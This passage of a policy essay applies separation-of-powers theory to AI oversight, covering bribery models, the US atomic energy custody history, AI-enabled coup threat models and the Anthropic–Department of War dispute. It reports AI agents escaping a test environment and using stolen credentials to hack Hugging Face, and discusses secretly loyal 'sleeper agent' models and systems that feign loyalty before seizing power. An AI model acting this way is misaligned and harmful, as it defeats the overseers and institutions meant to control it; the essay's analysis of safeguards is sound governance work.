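The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes disputed that last assumption in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). Madison expected officials to defend the department they belonged to. Levinson and Pildes argue that political parties soon took over American politics, and that officials came to compete and cooperate mainly along party lines. Congress and the president have a strong motive to investigate and obstruct each other when they belong to different parties, but most of that motive disappears when one party holds both branches, even though the Constitution has not changed.

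In the numerical example, if a party leader can make the legislature share its takings with the executive, the executive no longer has any reason to keep taxes down. Together they could take 100, so citizens would again have to allow them 20 a year, as they would with a single body. Montesquieu described the same fault in Venice, where one nobility controlled the separate bodies.

Party loyalty has limits. In August 1974 senior Republicans in Congress told President Nixon, a fellow Republican, that he no longer had the votes to survive impeachment, and he resigned. Each of them had his own voters to answer to. But Congress reached that point only after two years of scandal, and a check that slow would be of little use against a sudden seizure of power.

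Levinson and Pildes discuss, as one remedy, giving oversight powers to the opposition party as such, since it will have a motive to use them. Germany's constitution does something similar by letting a quarter of the Bundestag's members force a parliamentary inquiry.

AI developers and the bodies that oversee them could lose the opposing interests that lead them to restrain one another, even if no political party unites them and they remain formally separate. The same investors might fund a developer and the firm that audits it, or a regulator's staff might expect to work for the developer next. Developers, auditors and regulators might also all believe that their country has to build the most capable systems before a rival does, and so see every delay as dangerous.

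### Checks that make officials cheap to bribe

Voters sometimes choose to remove checks on a president. In Venezuela in 1999 and in Ecuador in 2008, they approved constitutions that strengthened the president. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) offers an explanation of why this can be rational. Its model has a poor majority and a rich minority that may organise as a lobby. A president without checks takes large rents but also taxes the rich and gives money to the poor. The lobby cannot afford to change his mind, because he already takes so much that he gains little from a bribe. Checks reduce his rents, perhaps to nothing, and a modest bribe then becomes very attractive. The poor may therefore accept a president who takes large rents if this stops the rich from buying his policies.

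The argument still holds if the model is changed so that the legislature can veto every item of policy, or so that the president sets taxes and the legislature spends the money, as Persson and colleagues recommend. In the second version, poor voters never choose checks and balances if politicians care enough about the welfare of their own group, but always choose them if politicians care mainly about rents and the lobby can never organise. The value of checks therefore depends on how easily outsiders can bribe the people who do the checking.

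Acemoglu and colleagues show that adding chambers with veto power can make checks more attractive to the majority, because a lobby then has to bribe every chamber. But this assumes that all the chambers represent the poor. Adding one that represents the rich may have the opposite effect, because it would further cut the president's rents and make him even cheaper to bribe.

The case for doing without checks depends on a president who shares his gains with the majority because he belongs to it. A faction in control of the most capable AI systems might have no such tie and face no election. The model's practical lesson for AI is to make overseers expensive to buy off. An official with a modest salary and a short contract who can delay a product worth billions would be an easy target for a job offer. Good pay, a ban on joining the developer for some years afterwards, and a requirement that several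 unconnected bodies approve a release would all make approval more expensive to buy.

### Who enforces the limits

All of the arrangements so far depend on vetoes being obeyed. But a ruler who controls the army can ignore a court, and a company that controls its own data centres can ignore an auditor. If another body has to enforce a veto, somebody has to restrain that body too.

The political scientist Barry Weingast proposed a solution to this regress in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). He argued that limits on a ruler hold when the people whose cooperation the ruler needs will withdraw it together after a breach. He imagined a ruler who can survive resistance from one of two groups of citizens but not from both.

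Suppose a ruler tries to take 3 units from one of two groups, and each group loses 1 unit if it resists. If both resist, the ruler fails and the targeted group ends up 2 units better off than if it had given in. The other group loses 1 unit and gains nothing, so it would rather not resist. The targeted group expects this and does not resist either, so the ruler can rob one group at a time.

The calculation changes if the game is repeated. The second group may be the next victim, and the first group will help it then only if it helps the first group now. If that promise of mutual aid is enough to deter the ruler, the second group gains by giving up 1 today to prevent a loss of 3, as long as the chance of that loss is greater than one in three. But other outcomes are possible, including one in which the ruler shares the proceeds with one group in return for its support.

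Even groups willing to help each other need to agree on what counts as a breach, or one may resist while the other is still unsure whether one has occurred. A constitution can settle this in advance. *Constitutions and Electoral Systems*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about elections, explaining that a president who loses steps down because everyone expects everyone else to follow the rules. Weingast's main historical case is England after the revolution of 1688, when two hostile parties, the Whigs and the Tories, agreed on a list of things a king must not do.

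This partly restores the case for parchment barriers. A written limit can't restrain anyone by itself, as Madison saw in Virginia and Pennsylvania, but it can help many people recognize at the same time that they should act. It does this well only if it is specific. If a developer promises to allow "appropriate external oversight", employees, customers, investors and regulators have no shared basis for acting together, since each might read the promise differently. Anyone could see a company break a promise to give a named evaluator 30 days with every new model before putting it to use.

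### Who builds, approves, audits and pays

For frontier AI, the theory favours having one body build a model and another approve it. The builder gains from a release, so the approver should not share in that gain. The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and policing nuclear technology, which put the conflict inside a single agency, whereas Madison wanted it to be between two departments. But an approver that suffered from bad releases and never benefited from good ones would reject too many models.

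The approver's consent also has to be necessary. If a ministry and a safety regulator could each exempt a developer from testing without the other's consent, either could trade away public safety for its own benefit. The ministry might do so to get early access to a model, and the regulator to avoid conflict.

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a more lenient one the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Pennsylvania's judges were in a similar position, because the legislature they were meant to restrain controlled their pay. One alternative is for a public body to assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. The auditors would then depend on the public body, so its budget and appointments would also need some protection, perhaps through fixed terms and multi-year funding.

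Information may be the hardest thing to divide. The company that builds an AI model predominates, as the legislature did in Madison's republics, because it knows far more about the model than anyone outside. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that made them. The public knows very little about this internal use. It could matter more than public release, because a company that uses its best model to speed up its own research may pull further ahead of its rivals, and may then prefer to keep that model to itself. The report warns that such a company could gain enough power undetected to disrupt democratic institutions.

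An agency that could veto only public releases could do nothing about a model that its developer never releases. Its power would fall well short of Madison's requirement that the means of defence be "commensurate to the danger of attack". The law may already reach further than regulators have assumed. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use.

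The report proposes that each company set up two bodies, a team and an overseeing board, to supervise its use of its own systems. Companies would also limit which employees can use the most advanced systems, and would share information about abilities, test results and safety measures with government agencies. The two bodies would know a great deal, but the company would presumably appoint and pay their members, so they would be weak by Madison's test. The agencies would be more independent but would know only what the company told them. Connecting the internal bodies to the agencies would make sense, for example by giving the board a legal duty to report to the agency and protecting board members against dismissal. Madison proposed something similar, an alliance between the weaker department and the weaker branch of the stronger one.

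Developers can also choose to submit to a check. In *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010) compare a president who must obtain the consent of Congress with one who may either seek it or act alone, an arrangement they call "opt-in checks". In their model, voters guard against biased politicians through lopsided electoral rewards and punishments, and rely less on this crude method when there are internal checks. They also find that adding a veto player does not necessarily make policy change less likely, which qualifies Tsebelis's theory that veto players produce deadlock. An AI company that invites an outside evaluator has opted in to a check, but usually a weaker one than a vote of Congress, because the evaluator can publish its findings but cannot forbid anything.

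### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how much such a check depends on the company's own staff. In July the company had revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

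On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it did not say publicly what the information was. The company called this a breach of trust, said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, and denied that the dismissals had to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

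The researchers gave their account in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but had given him no further details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged it to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute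 Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

Nobody outside can tell from these statements who is right. A company that has just had an incident with stolen credentials has good reason to be strict about secrets, and some of what an evaluator learns could help an attacker. But OpenAI may also have removed people because they told its evaluator too much. OpenAI holds the evidence that would settle the question, and it also wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty. METR's report came out more than a month before the dismissals became public, so the check worked at least as far as publication. The greater risk is that employees will answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously in the next investigation, though the only evidence for this so far is the researchers' own fears.

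Madison's judges could risk offending the legislature because it could neither dismiss them at will nor cut their pay. Employees who deal with an outside evaluator usually have no such protection. Before an investigation starts, a developer and an evaluator could agree in writing on what staff may disclose, and let an outside arbitrator rule on any alleged breach before the company dismisses anyone. The company could still suspend an employee's access to its secrets in the meantime. This arrangement would reduce the company's control over its confidential information, and the arbitrator would be one more person who might leak it.

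## How the United States divided control of atomic energy

When the Second World War ended, the US Army controlled the only atomic bombs in the world and everything needed to make more. Congress spent the following year deciding who should take over. This is the closest historical case to dividing authority over AI, because legislators designed checks on a single strategic technology almost from scratch, and the system lasted long enough for its faults to show.

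The first bill came from the War Department and was introduced on 3 October 1945. It would have given a powerful commission broad control of atomic energy, let serving officers hold senior posts, and made it hard for the president to remove the people in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) records that President Truman supported the bill at first, but privately withdrew his backing after his staff noticed how much authority he would lose. Many scientists from the wartime bomb project also opposed the bill. Senator Brien McMahon wrote a rival bill that put civilians in charge, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

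### The division of powers in the 1946 Act

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five full-time members. The commission owned all fissile material, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. It also owned the weapons and every plant that could produce a bomb's worth of material in a reasonable time. Private researchers could receive fissile material, but never enough for a weapon. Three other authorities shared in the commission's work.

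| Holder | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Owned materials, plants and weapons; made bombs; licensed private uses | Needed the president's consent to make bombs, renewed at least once a year |
| President | Set the yearly output of fissile material; could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces | Needed the Senate's consent to appoint commissioners |
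| Military Liaison Committee | Saw all the commission's military work; could take objections through the service secretaries to the president | Could not overrule the commission |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Received full and current information; handled every bill on atomic energy | Needed both houses of Congress to pass a law |

The Act gave the military a say, but neither the military nor the commission had a veto. If they disagreed, the president decided. The Act also did not specify who could order the use of a bomb. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in The President and the Bomb, an online archive of documents on nuclear command, points out that the law covers custody of the weapons, meaning who physically has them, but not their use. The system could therefore stop a general from acting without the president, but it did little to restrain the president.

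### The dispute over custody

The army transferred its bombs to the commission in the last weeks of 1946. When the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed Truman in April 1947, the country had only about 13 weapons, none assembled. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) is the fullest account of what happened next. Defense officials compiled it from their department's records, so it covers the military's case more fully than the commission's.

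The armed forces soon asked to regain custody of the bombs. In 1948 General Kenneth Nichols, who led the military's atomic weapons organisation, argued that authority should run in one clear line from the president to the units that would fight. He wrote that a function "controlled by two masters" could fail through confusion even when nobody was negligent. Planners needed to know each weapon's location and condition, and crews needed experience handling, assembling and repairing the bombs to rely on them in battle.

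Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory where the bombs had been designed, replied that they were too complex for the military to look after. Inspecting the bombs also taught people how to improve them, so he wanted those who understood the design to keep custody. Lilienthal conceded only that the commission could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases.

After the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, Truman sent bombers to Europe but kept the bombs in the United States. On 21 July 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked him to transfer custody of the stockpile to the military. Truman refused, citing public policy, the close link between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world.

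The commission kept legal custody but was already losing practical control. By 1950 one storage site had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who did the inspection and maintenance under the commission's supervision. The commission had too few staff to do this work alone and did not plan to hire more, which made Bradbury's technical argument much weaker.

The transfer could be gradual because crews could store the nuclear cores of the early bombs separately from the rest of the weapons.

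| Date of decision | What the president let the military hold |
|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Non-nuclear parts of bombs, in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers |
| April 1951 | A small number of nuclear cores, sent to Guam |
| September 1952 | In principle, all weapons overseas and as many at home as readiness required |
| June 1953 | Enough cores to match the non-nuclear parts already on ships and at overseas bases that needed no other country's consent |
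| December 1954 | Weapons on operational bases within the United States |
| August 1955 | All weapons dispersed to bases and ships, except those above 600 kilotons |
| February 1959 | The larger dispersed weapons too, leaving the commission only a central reserve |

The 1946 Act gave presidents the power to make these decisions without a new vote of Congress. They did not need the commission's agreement either. In April 1951 the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, heard that the military had asked for nuclear cores and called the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the request by the time he saw Dean.

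The readiness argument became stronger as the stockpile grew to about 12,000 weapons by 1959. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted bombs near the aircraft that would carry them, because they expected to use many in the first few days of a war. Spreading the weapons out would also make it harder for an enemy to destroy them all. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays in authorising transfers and notifying the people who had to make them.

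The government responded by weakening the check further. In April 1956, President Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of all finished weapons to the military if a senior commander declared a defence emergency. From February 1957, military officers acted as the commission's custodians for the largest weapons at every dispersed site. These officers served both the commission and the military, which remained legally separate.

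Under civilian custody, a commander who wanted to use a bomb without orders would have needed another agency to hand over its core. Once the military held complete weapons, the main protection against unauthorized use was its own discipline and procedures. The commission also lost a possible say in decisions about using the weapons, since Dean had left his 1951 meeting with the impression that Truman would consult it.

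No American officer is known to have used a nuclear weapon without authority after the transfers, so it is hard to prove that civilian custody was necessary. But members of the Joint Committee found some reason to worry when they toured American weapons sites in Europe in late 1960. Bombs were mounted on allied aircraft, ready for use at short notice and with only limited American control. The members doubted that this was legal and recommended fitting every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe with a "permissive action link", a lock that opens only with the right code.

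President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in 1962. They restored a joint-consent rule, since the crew had the weapon but someone else had the code. They also answered much of the military's objection, because sending a code is faster than transporting a bomb. The Department of Defense history concludes that the department had won its battle for custody but was about to lose "the war for control of nuclear weapons".

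### A second weapons laboratory

The commission also came to have two competing laboratories designing nuclear weapons. Until 1952 Los Alamos was the country's only one. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and campaigned for a competitor, with support from the air force and the Joint Committee. The commission's scientific advisers feared that a second laboratory would draw scarce talent away from the first, but the commission gave way, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

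Los Alamos successfully tested a full-scale hydrogen device only two months later, so Livermore was not needed to correct the delay that had prompted its creation. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed. It later designed the compact warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, and the commission gained a second group of experts who could criticise Los Alamos's designs and offer alternatives. Nobody can say how much of this a larger Los Alamos would have achieved.

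The Atomic Energy Commission funded both Los Alamos and Livermore, and neither laboratory had authority over the other. Competition gave each a reason to find faults in the other's work, but not to ask whether the country needed another weapon, since both stood to gain from more work. When Eisenhower was considering a halt to nuclear tests in 1957, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, Livermore's co-founder, told him that further testing could produce bombs with much less fallout. A second AI laboratory with the same funder might likewise expose the first's technical mistakes, but it might also argue for faster development.

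### Promoter and regulator

The 1946 Act told the commission to encourage research and useful applications of atomic energy, and also let it set safety standards. Combining these roles mattered little while the government owned the whole industry. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept the commission but let private companies build and run reactors under licence. The commission then had to persuade companies to invest in reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe, and a strict safety decision could make companies less willing to invest.

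As more reactors came into service, critics argued that the Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's procedures for considering environmental damage did not comply with the law. The 1973 oil crisis also led Congress to want a single agency to develop all sources of energy. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its licensing and safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It moved the research, the promotion of nuclear power and the weapons programme to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

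Separation removed the conflict, but some critics think it made the regulator too strict, and they blame it for the collapse in orders for new reactors in the late 1970s. Rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity also contributed, so the collapse is weak evidence against separation. Congress evidently partly agreed that the regulator was too strict, because in 2024 it told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

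### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Joint Committee had nine members from each house of Congress, and no more than five from each house could belong to the same party. In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal called it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. The committee wrote a single bill for both houses, and if the houses passed different versions, committee members negotiated the compromise. From 1951, the commission had to submit some of its decisions to the committee 30 days before they took effect, which gave Congress a chance to block them.

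The Joint Committee's right to information was just as important. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress placed the same duty on the Defense Department. The committee could therefore object before officials made a final decision. It also guarded its information from other legislators. Senator Stuart Symington had served for 18 years on the Senate Armed Services Committee but did not learn how many atomic weapons the military had, or where they were, until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

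The committee's members also wanted nuclear energy to succeed. Green and Rosenthal thought the country would almost certainly have invested substantially less in it if ordinary committees had been in charge. The Joint Committee defended the commission against critics elsewhere in Congress and pressed it to build civilian reactors faster. By 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

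The committee deserved both the praise and the criticism, because its strictness depended on what its members wanted. The Defense Department had bypassed agreements that the committee had a right to review, so members were defending their own authority with the 1960 inspection in Europe, as Madison would have hoped. But strict reactor safety would have slowed a programme that many of them had spent years building. The limit on how many members could come from one party did not help, because members of both parties supported nuclear power.

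By the early 1970s some of the Joint Committee's own members had begun to doubt that mission, and other committees were taking over parts of its work. In January 1977 the Democratic majority in the House stripped it of its power. Its opponents thought it listened only to the nuclear lobby and had mishandled the spread of nuclear technology to other countries. Both houses voted in August to abolish it, and the law reassigning its functions (US Congress, 1977) received final approval on 20 September.

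### What carries over to AI

In 1946 the government already owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so Congress mostly had to move property from one public body to another. Private companies now train the leading AI models, so a law like the 1946 Act would require the government to take over assets built largely with private money. The period after 1954, when companies ran reactors under licence, is a better guide for AI. It suggests that a ministry responsible for making a country's AI industry succeed should not also decide which models are safe.

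Fissile material is easier to control than model weights. The commission could safely distribute plutonium in amounts too small to make a bomb. Anyone with a complete copy of a model's weights has the whole model, and copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal a theft. Computing power is more like fissile material, since advanced chips are physical objects that an authority can count. However, developers need less of it each year to reach a given level of ability. A licensing threshold based on computing power would therefore have to keep falling, and would apply to more people as it fell.

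The slow transfer of custody would also be hard to repeat with AI. Presidents could give the military some bombs and see how the arrangement worked before adding more, but a defence ministry with one copy of a model's weights could run as many copies as its computers allowed. Something like the permissive action link might still be possible if the weights stayed encrypted except inside chips that needed keys from two separate bodies. That protection would fail as soon as somebody obtained an unencrypted copy, so the lock would have to be in place before the transfer, whereas the locks on nuclear weapons were added afterwards.

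Military agencies will probably make the readiness argument again. An agency that expects AI-driven cyberattacks to unfold in minutes could reasonably argue for holding its own model and using it without waiting for outside approval. If a president alone can grant each exception, the exceptions may add up as they did in the 1950s. Requiring Congress to approve each major extension would slow that buildup, though it could also delay a justified extension.

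Legislators would also need to know what the agencies were doing. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee military and intelligence uses. It adds that companies may be unable to monitor these uses because government contracts often forbid keeping the data. It recommends comprehensive logs of government AI use and automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies, such as congressional committees. This would give Congress something like the Joint Committee's right to current information. The reports should go to at least two committees, including one whose members have no stake in the programme's growth.

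## What AI does to checks that depend on human cooperation

A president who ignores a court still needs soldiers to guard the palace, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse. Few constitutions mention this check, but the checks they do contain depend on it. Weingast argues that citizens can restrain a ruler by withdrawing their cooperation together, but this works only while the ruler needs that cooperation. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers might end that need.

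### South Korea's night of martial law

On the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. A military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and soldiers and police went to the Assembly building. The constitution checks this power by requiring the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. But the members had to reach the chamber to vote, and police were blocking the gates.

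Crowds gathered, some legislators climbed the fence, and their staff piled furniture against the doors to keep the troops out. At about one in the morning all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

The soldiers could probably have stopped the vote. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, which Yoon denied. The troops did neither. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

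Hardly anyone mutinied that night, but many soldiers deployed as ordered and then moved slowly, which is easy for a person to do and hard for a commander to punish at the time. A machine built to carry out orders promptly would not delay like this. Still, human reluctance is an unreliable check. In May 1980, also under martial law, South Korean troops killed well over a hundred civilians in Gwangju.

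### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could seize power by using advanced AI in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need. The most likely perpetrators are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The paper focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and it identifies three risk factors.

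The first is AI that is loyal only to the leader of an institution, which removes the check that worked in Seoul. In one of the paper's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict, so some robots would follow illegal orders. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work. The proposed safeguard is to divide command so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and to require the systems to follow the law.

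Hidden loyalties remove a different check, the power of auditors and buyers to reject a dangerous system. If AI systems have replaced a company's engineers, the chief executive might order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors. Eventually, an army could buy robots that pass every test and later turn on the government. Forethought points to experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they get a chance to act. It recommends that several independent groups test each model, that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished system, and that security measures apply even to senior executives. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers.

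Buying from several suppliers can make a coup less likely or more likely, depending on how many compromised systems the coup needs. Suppose that three suppliers each provide a third of an army's robots, and that each has an independent 10% chance of delivering robots with a hidden loyalty to the same plotter. If a coup needs two thirds of the robots, the chance that the plotter has enough is 2.8%, compared with 10% under a single supplier. If one third is enough, the chance rises to 27%. The paper notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects well only if the remaining forces can and will fight back.

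The third risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves, citing security or productivity, and use them to design weapons, hack into military robots or find weaknesses in a constitution. Rivals and overseers would then lack the capabilities to act as a check. There would also be fewer potential whistleblowers, since a secret weapons programme run by AI would need few human staff. Forethought recommends giving several independent parties access to the same capabilities, having companies tell outsiders how they use their computing power, and building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

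Power could also become concentrated without a coup, through slower routes that Hadshar describes in a profile of the problem for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If AI replaces most workers, income and bargaining power may flow to whoever owns the AI. If people also depend on AI for news and advice, its owners might make it harder for them to notice what is happening or to organise against it. Each step could be legal and popular. Because the loss of influence would be gradual, there may be no clear moment for a court or an army to respond, as there is in an attempted coup. Competition law, taxation and a varied supply of information would probably protect against these routes better than military safeguards.

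### Reasons to doubt the scenario

All three risk factors depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two also depend on governments and armies adopting it widely. Automation will take time, officers who could lose their commands have strong reason to resist it, and armies are cautious about new weapons. Davidson and his co-authors accept that military AI will face heavy scrutiny, but they expect pressure from foreign rivals and from leaders to weaken that scrutiny.

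As long as an army consists mostly of people, coup plotters with some loyal machines must still win over the human soldiers. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) argues that soldiers in a coup tend to join whichever side they expect to win, so plotters try to make success look certain. A few thousand robots might help create that impression, but they might lose if the rest of a large army opposed them.

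A plotter might also be unable to make advanced AI reliably loyal, but that offers little reassurance. Forethought argues that people may attempt a coup with systems that only appear loyal, and that the coup could succeed, at least until the systems seized power for themselves.

Another difficulty is that a leader who wants to seize power may first abolish the safeguards. The paper admits this, but argues that some safeguards need more than one person's consent to remove, and that leaders may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity arises. That seems reasonable for countries where courts and legislatures still work, but it offers much less to people who already live under a dictator.

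### Why independent checks may fail together

Dividing authority assumes the people doing the checking can understand what they are checking. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers an extreme case, a superintelligent AI that holds limited authority over people who cannot understand it. Rost proposes six conditions for such an arrangement: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the AI, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience under stress.

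Four of them fail for structural reasons: legitimacy, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience. Legitimacy fails because citizens cannot follow the reasons for decisions that bind them. Freedom from domination fails because people could not effectively contest the AI's decisions, even if it always treated them well. Limits on scope fail because an AI that is better than any human institution at every task creates constant pressure to give it more tasks. Rost thinks better institutional design might repair limits on scope and resilience, but that legitimacy and freedom from domination need new political theory. Accountability and correction are not among the four, though Rost leaves open whether people can make a system accept correction when it is capable enough to resist.

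Central banks and constitutional courts also know more than the people they serve, but legislators, journalists and other experts can roughly follow what they do, so each check can work separately. When nobody can follow the decisions, the checks weaken together because they all depend on people understanding those decisions.

Suppose an auditor, a legislature and a court each independently catch 70% of abuses when they understand the AI system involved. An abuse then escapes all three 2.7% of the time. If there is a 40% chance that none of them understands the system, and so none catches the abuse, it escapes about 42% of the time. Because the same lack of understanding would make all three fail together, adding a fourth overseer with the same limits would hardly help.

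Rost's conclusions come from a conceptual framework, and the six conditions are so demanding that existing institutions don't fully meet them all. The paper also concerns an AI that governs, whereas in an AI-enabled coup the AI serves human rulers. Yet overseers without comparable AI could face a similar problem with a company or ministry that has it. Rost cites evidence that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models, so the gap need not be permanent.

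### Anthropic's two contract limits

AI companies might act as a check by refusing to let governments use their systems for certain purposes. The fullest test so far is a dispute between Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out its history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

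American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions caused no difficulty for a long time. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

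That autumn the department planned to put Claude on its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. According to the Maryland radio station WFMD, the department's spokesman said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. So the two sides disagreed mainly about who could rule out these uses, and less about whether the military planned them.

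On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He called its concerns understandable, but said suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

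Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to do no business with Anthropic. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces. On 3 March he formalized the designation under two separate laws, and six days later Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court.

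### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which docketed the case on 2 April, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). In court, the Justice Department retreated from part of Hegseth's boycott, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

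On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

| Question | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
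| Which law did Hegseth use? | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference does it cover? | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes, it punished Anthropic for criticism | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
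| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it had no hearing before the penalty | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards |

Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but found that it had gone further and punished a critic. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March calling the company hostile and the risk unacceptable. Two days later he emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganisations had moved the job to his office. Either way, the same official negotiated with the company and judged whether it was dangerous. Lin also found no sign that the department had considered milder measures, which the law required it to do.

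Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim. It argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president authority to order every agency to stop using its technology. Judge Lin replied that exceeding a statute does not by itself violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had mentioned procurement laws and Congress's power of the purse only in passing. She found that it had therefore not proved that the president clearly lacked the authority. She still blocked the agencies from carrying out the order, because it violated free speech and due process. That protection rested on the company's own rights rather than on the division of power between president and Congress. A similar ban imposed quietly, after a hearing, might be much harder to stop.

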